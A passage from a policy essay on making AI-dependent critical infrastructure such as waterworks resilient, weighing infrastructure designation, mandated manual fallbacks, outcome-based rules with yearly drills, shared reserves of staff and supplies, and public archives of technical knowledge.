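The American Security Project proposes a narrower version, with AI data centres as the 17th sector and an authority to coordinate their dependence on water and power. Bob Kolasky, a co-author of the Carnegie paper and a former CISA official, told CyberScoop he believes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually get the designation.

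Designation could make AI services more reliable, and a lead agency might find out which utilities depend on which models. But it wouldn't help waterworks staff dose chemicals by hand. Managers might even worry less about depending on AI if they assume the government will keep it running. Designation therefore seems a reasonable addition to fallbacks but a poor substitute for them.

### The case against new mandates

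If the true chance of a five-day loss is 0.1% a year, a compulsory fallback wastes £238,000 a year at the invented waterworks. Requiring one at a thousand similar plants would waste £238 million a year that could be spent on replacing leaking pipes. Small utilities would find it harder to pay. In a village of 5,000 people, a fallback costing £50,000 a year would cost each person £10 rather than 60 pence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a volunteer project to help such operators, describes them as often lacking incentives, information or resources.

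Mandates can also delay benefits. A learned controller that responds to a muddy river faster than people do may prevent some illness, and every month of extra paperwork postpones that benefit. The harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have stayed well.

Companies may also meet a rule only on paper. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, US regulators approved a BP oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses among the local wildlife and named an expert who had died years earlier. SC Media's opinion piece *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports designation but warns that rigid checklists go out of date almost immediately.

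Rules can make shared failures more likely. The American Security Project argues that overlapping regulations concentrate the market in a few companies, which creates single points of failure. If only the largest supplier can afford to comply, more waterworks will use the same controller.

These objections are serious, but voluntary advice has a bad record too. After freezing weather led to blackouts in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended that power companies protect their plants against the cold. Many companies didn't, and in February 2021 a harder freeze left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power. The state counted 246 deaths, and Texas then made weatherproofing compulsory.

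The objections are much weaker against a rule that specifies a result and lets the company choose the method. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), draft advice from the US president's science council, gives the example that no more than 50,000 people should be without a service such as water, food or electricity for more than a week. It also suggests measuring how well an organisation can switch to manual operation and how long it needs to restart from nothing. The example target would allow half a million people to go without water for five days, so a water regulator should choose a shorter limit.

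The regulator could, for instance, require 50 litres of water per person per day within 24 hours of losing any one system, and send an inspector to a live test every year. Operators would find it hard to meet this requirement with documents alone. The requirement could be lighter where less is at stake, as Sharma and Pursiainen match four kinds of oversight to infrastructure sectors partly by how severe a failure would be. For small operators, the Institute for Security and Technology's project suggests a "Day Without Internet", an inexpensive drill in which staff work manually.

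Fist, Khan and colleagues offer useful tests for such a rule in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, although they wrote them for policies on automated AI research. They prefer measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risk proves unlikely, that barely slow the spread of existing AI, and that don't create a regulator someone could easily misuse. A licence for every software update does badly on these tests, while a yearly drill does well because it also prepares the plant for floods and cyberattacks.

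techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, from a British industry association, recommends adding AI to existing incident-reporting rules instead of writing new ones. It also wants the government to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it. New York has started in a similar way, by ordering its utilities to list their AI systems. A regulator needs such a list before it can tell which fallbacks matter most.

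### What no single company can arrange

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change, and they urge institutional reform. RAND (March 2026) had already argued that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy. The OT Cyber Coalition reached a similar view on infrastructure in its November industry report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, after discussions with nearly 70 people.

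Resilience has many advocates, but it is probably still underfunded because the people who decide on the spending often don't bear the losses. Mukunda describes the same problem with US flood protection in *Americans are better preppers than their government*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that each dollar spent on flood protection prevents $3 to $4 of damage over 30 years, yet the government has repeatedly put off protecting New York Harbor.

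Mukunda also tells how Victorian London came to pay for its sewers. Cholera killed nearly 25,000 Londoners in 1849 and 1854, but Parliament still did not fund the work. In the hot summer of 1858 the stink of the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament, and a bill to pay for the sewers became law in 18 days. It let the city borrow £3 million with a government guarantee and repay it through a tax on Londoners over 40 years.

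National stockpiles are a modern example of a shared cost. The US Strategic National Stockpile holds medicines and medical equipment for emergencies, and Congress gave it about $965 million in 2023, or roughly $3 per American. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic it had about 12 million N95 masks, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. It had so few partly because the government had handed out most of its masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. A national store of chlorine, pumps and mobile treatment units would also need money every year to replace whatever expired or was handed out.

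Switzerland requires importers of staple foods, fuels and some medicines to hold much of the country's reserve, typically enough for three or four months. They recover the cost through charges on the goods. Since every importer faces the same rule, none can undercut the others by keeping less.

Governments could also organise a shared reserve of skilled staff. If the 20 waterworks only ever fail one at a time, 20 reservists could serve them all, but a bad update that stops every plant at once would require 400. Governments can't choose the right number without knowing how many plants share a controller.

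Limiting how many plants can share a controller would make the reserve cheaper. If no controller could run more than five of the 20 plants, a bad update would stop at most five, and 100 reservists would be enough. But some towns would have to accept a worse or more expensive controller, and the limit wouldn't help if the rival controllers all ran in one company's data centre. Britain's approach of supervising a dominant supplier would let towns keep the controller they prefer, but all of that supplier's customers would still be exposed to the same mistake.

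Technical knowledge needs public protection too, because a supplier gains little from helping its customers manage without it. Fogbank was hard to produce again partly because its makers had kept poor records. A law could require makers of essential medicines and control systems to deposit their code, training data, process records and samples in a public archive, which would release them if the maker closed or withdrew the product. Companies would reasonably worry about their trade secrets, and the archive would be a target for theft, so it should keep the most sensitive material offline. It should also pay engineers to rebuild a product from its files every few years, since missing steps often show up only when someone tries to follow the instructions.
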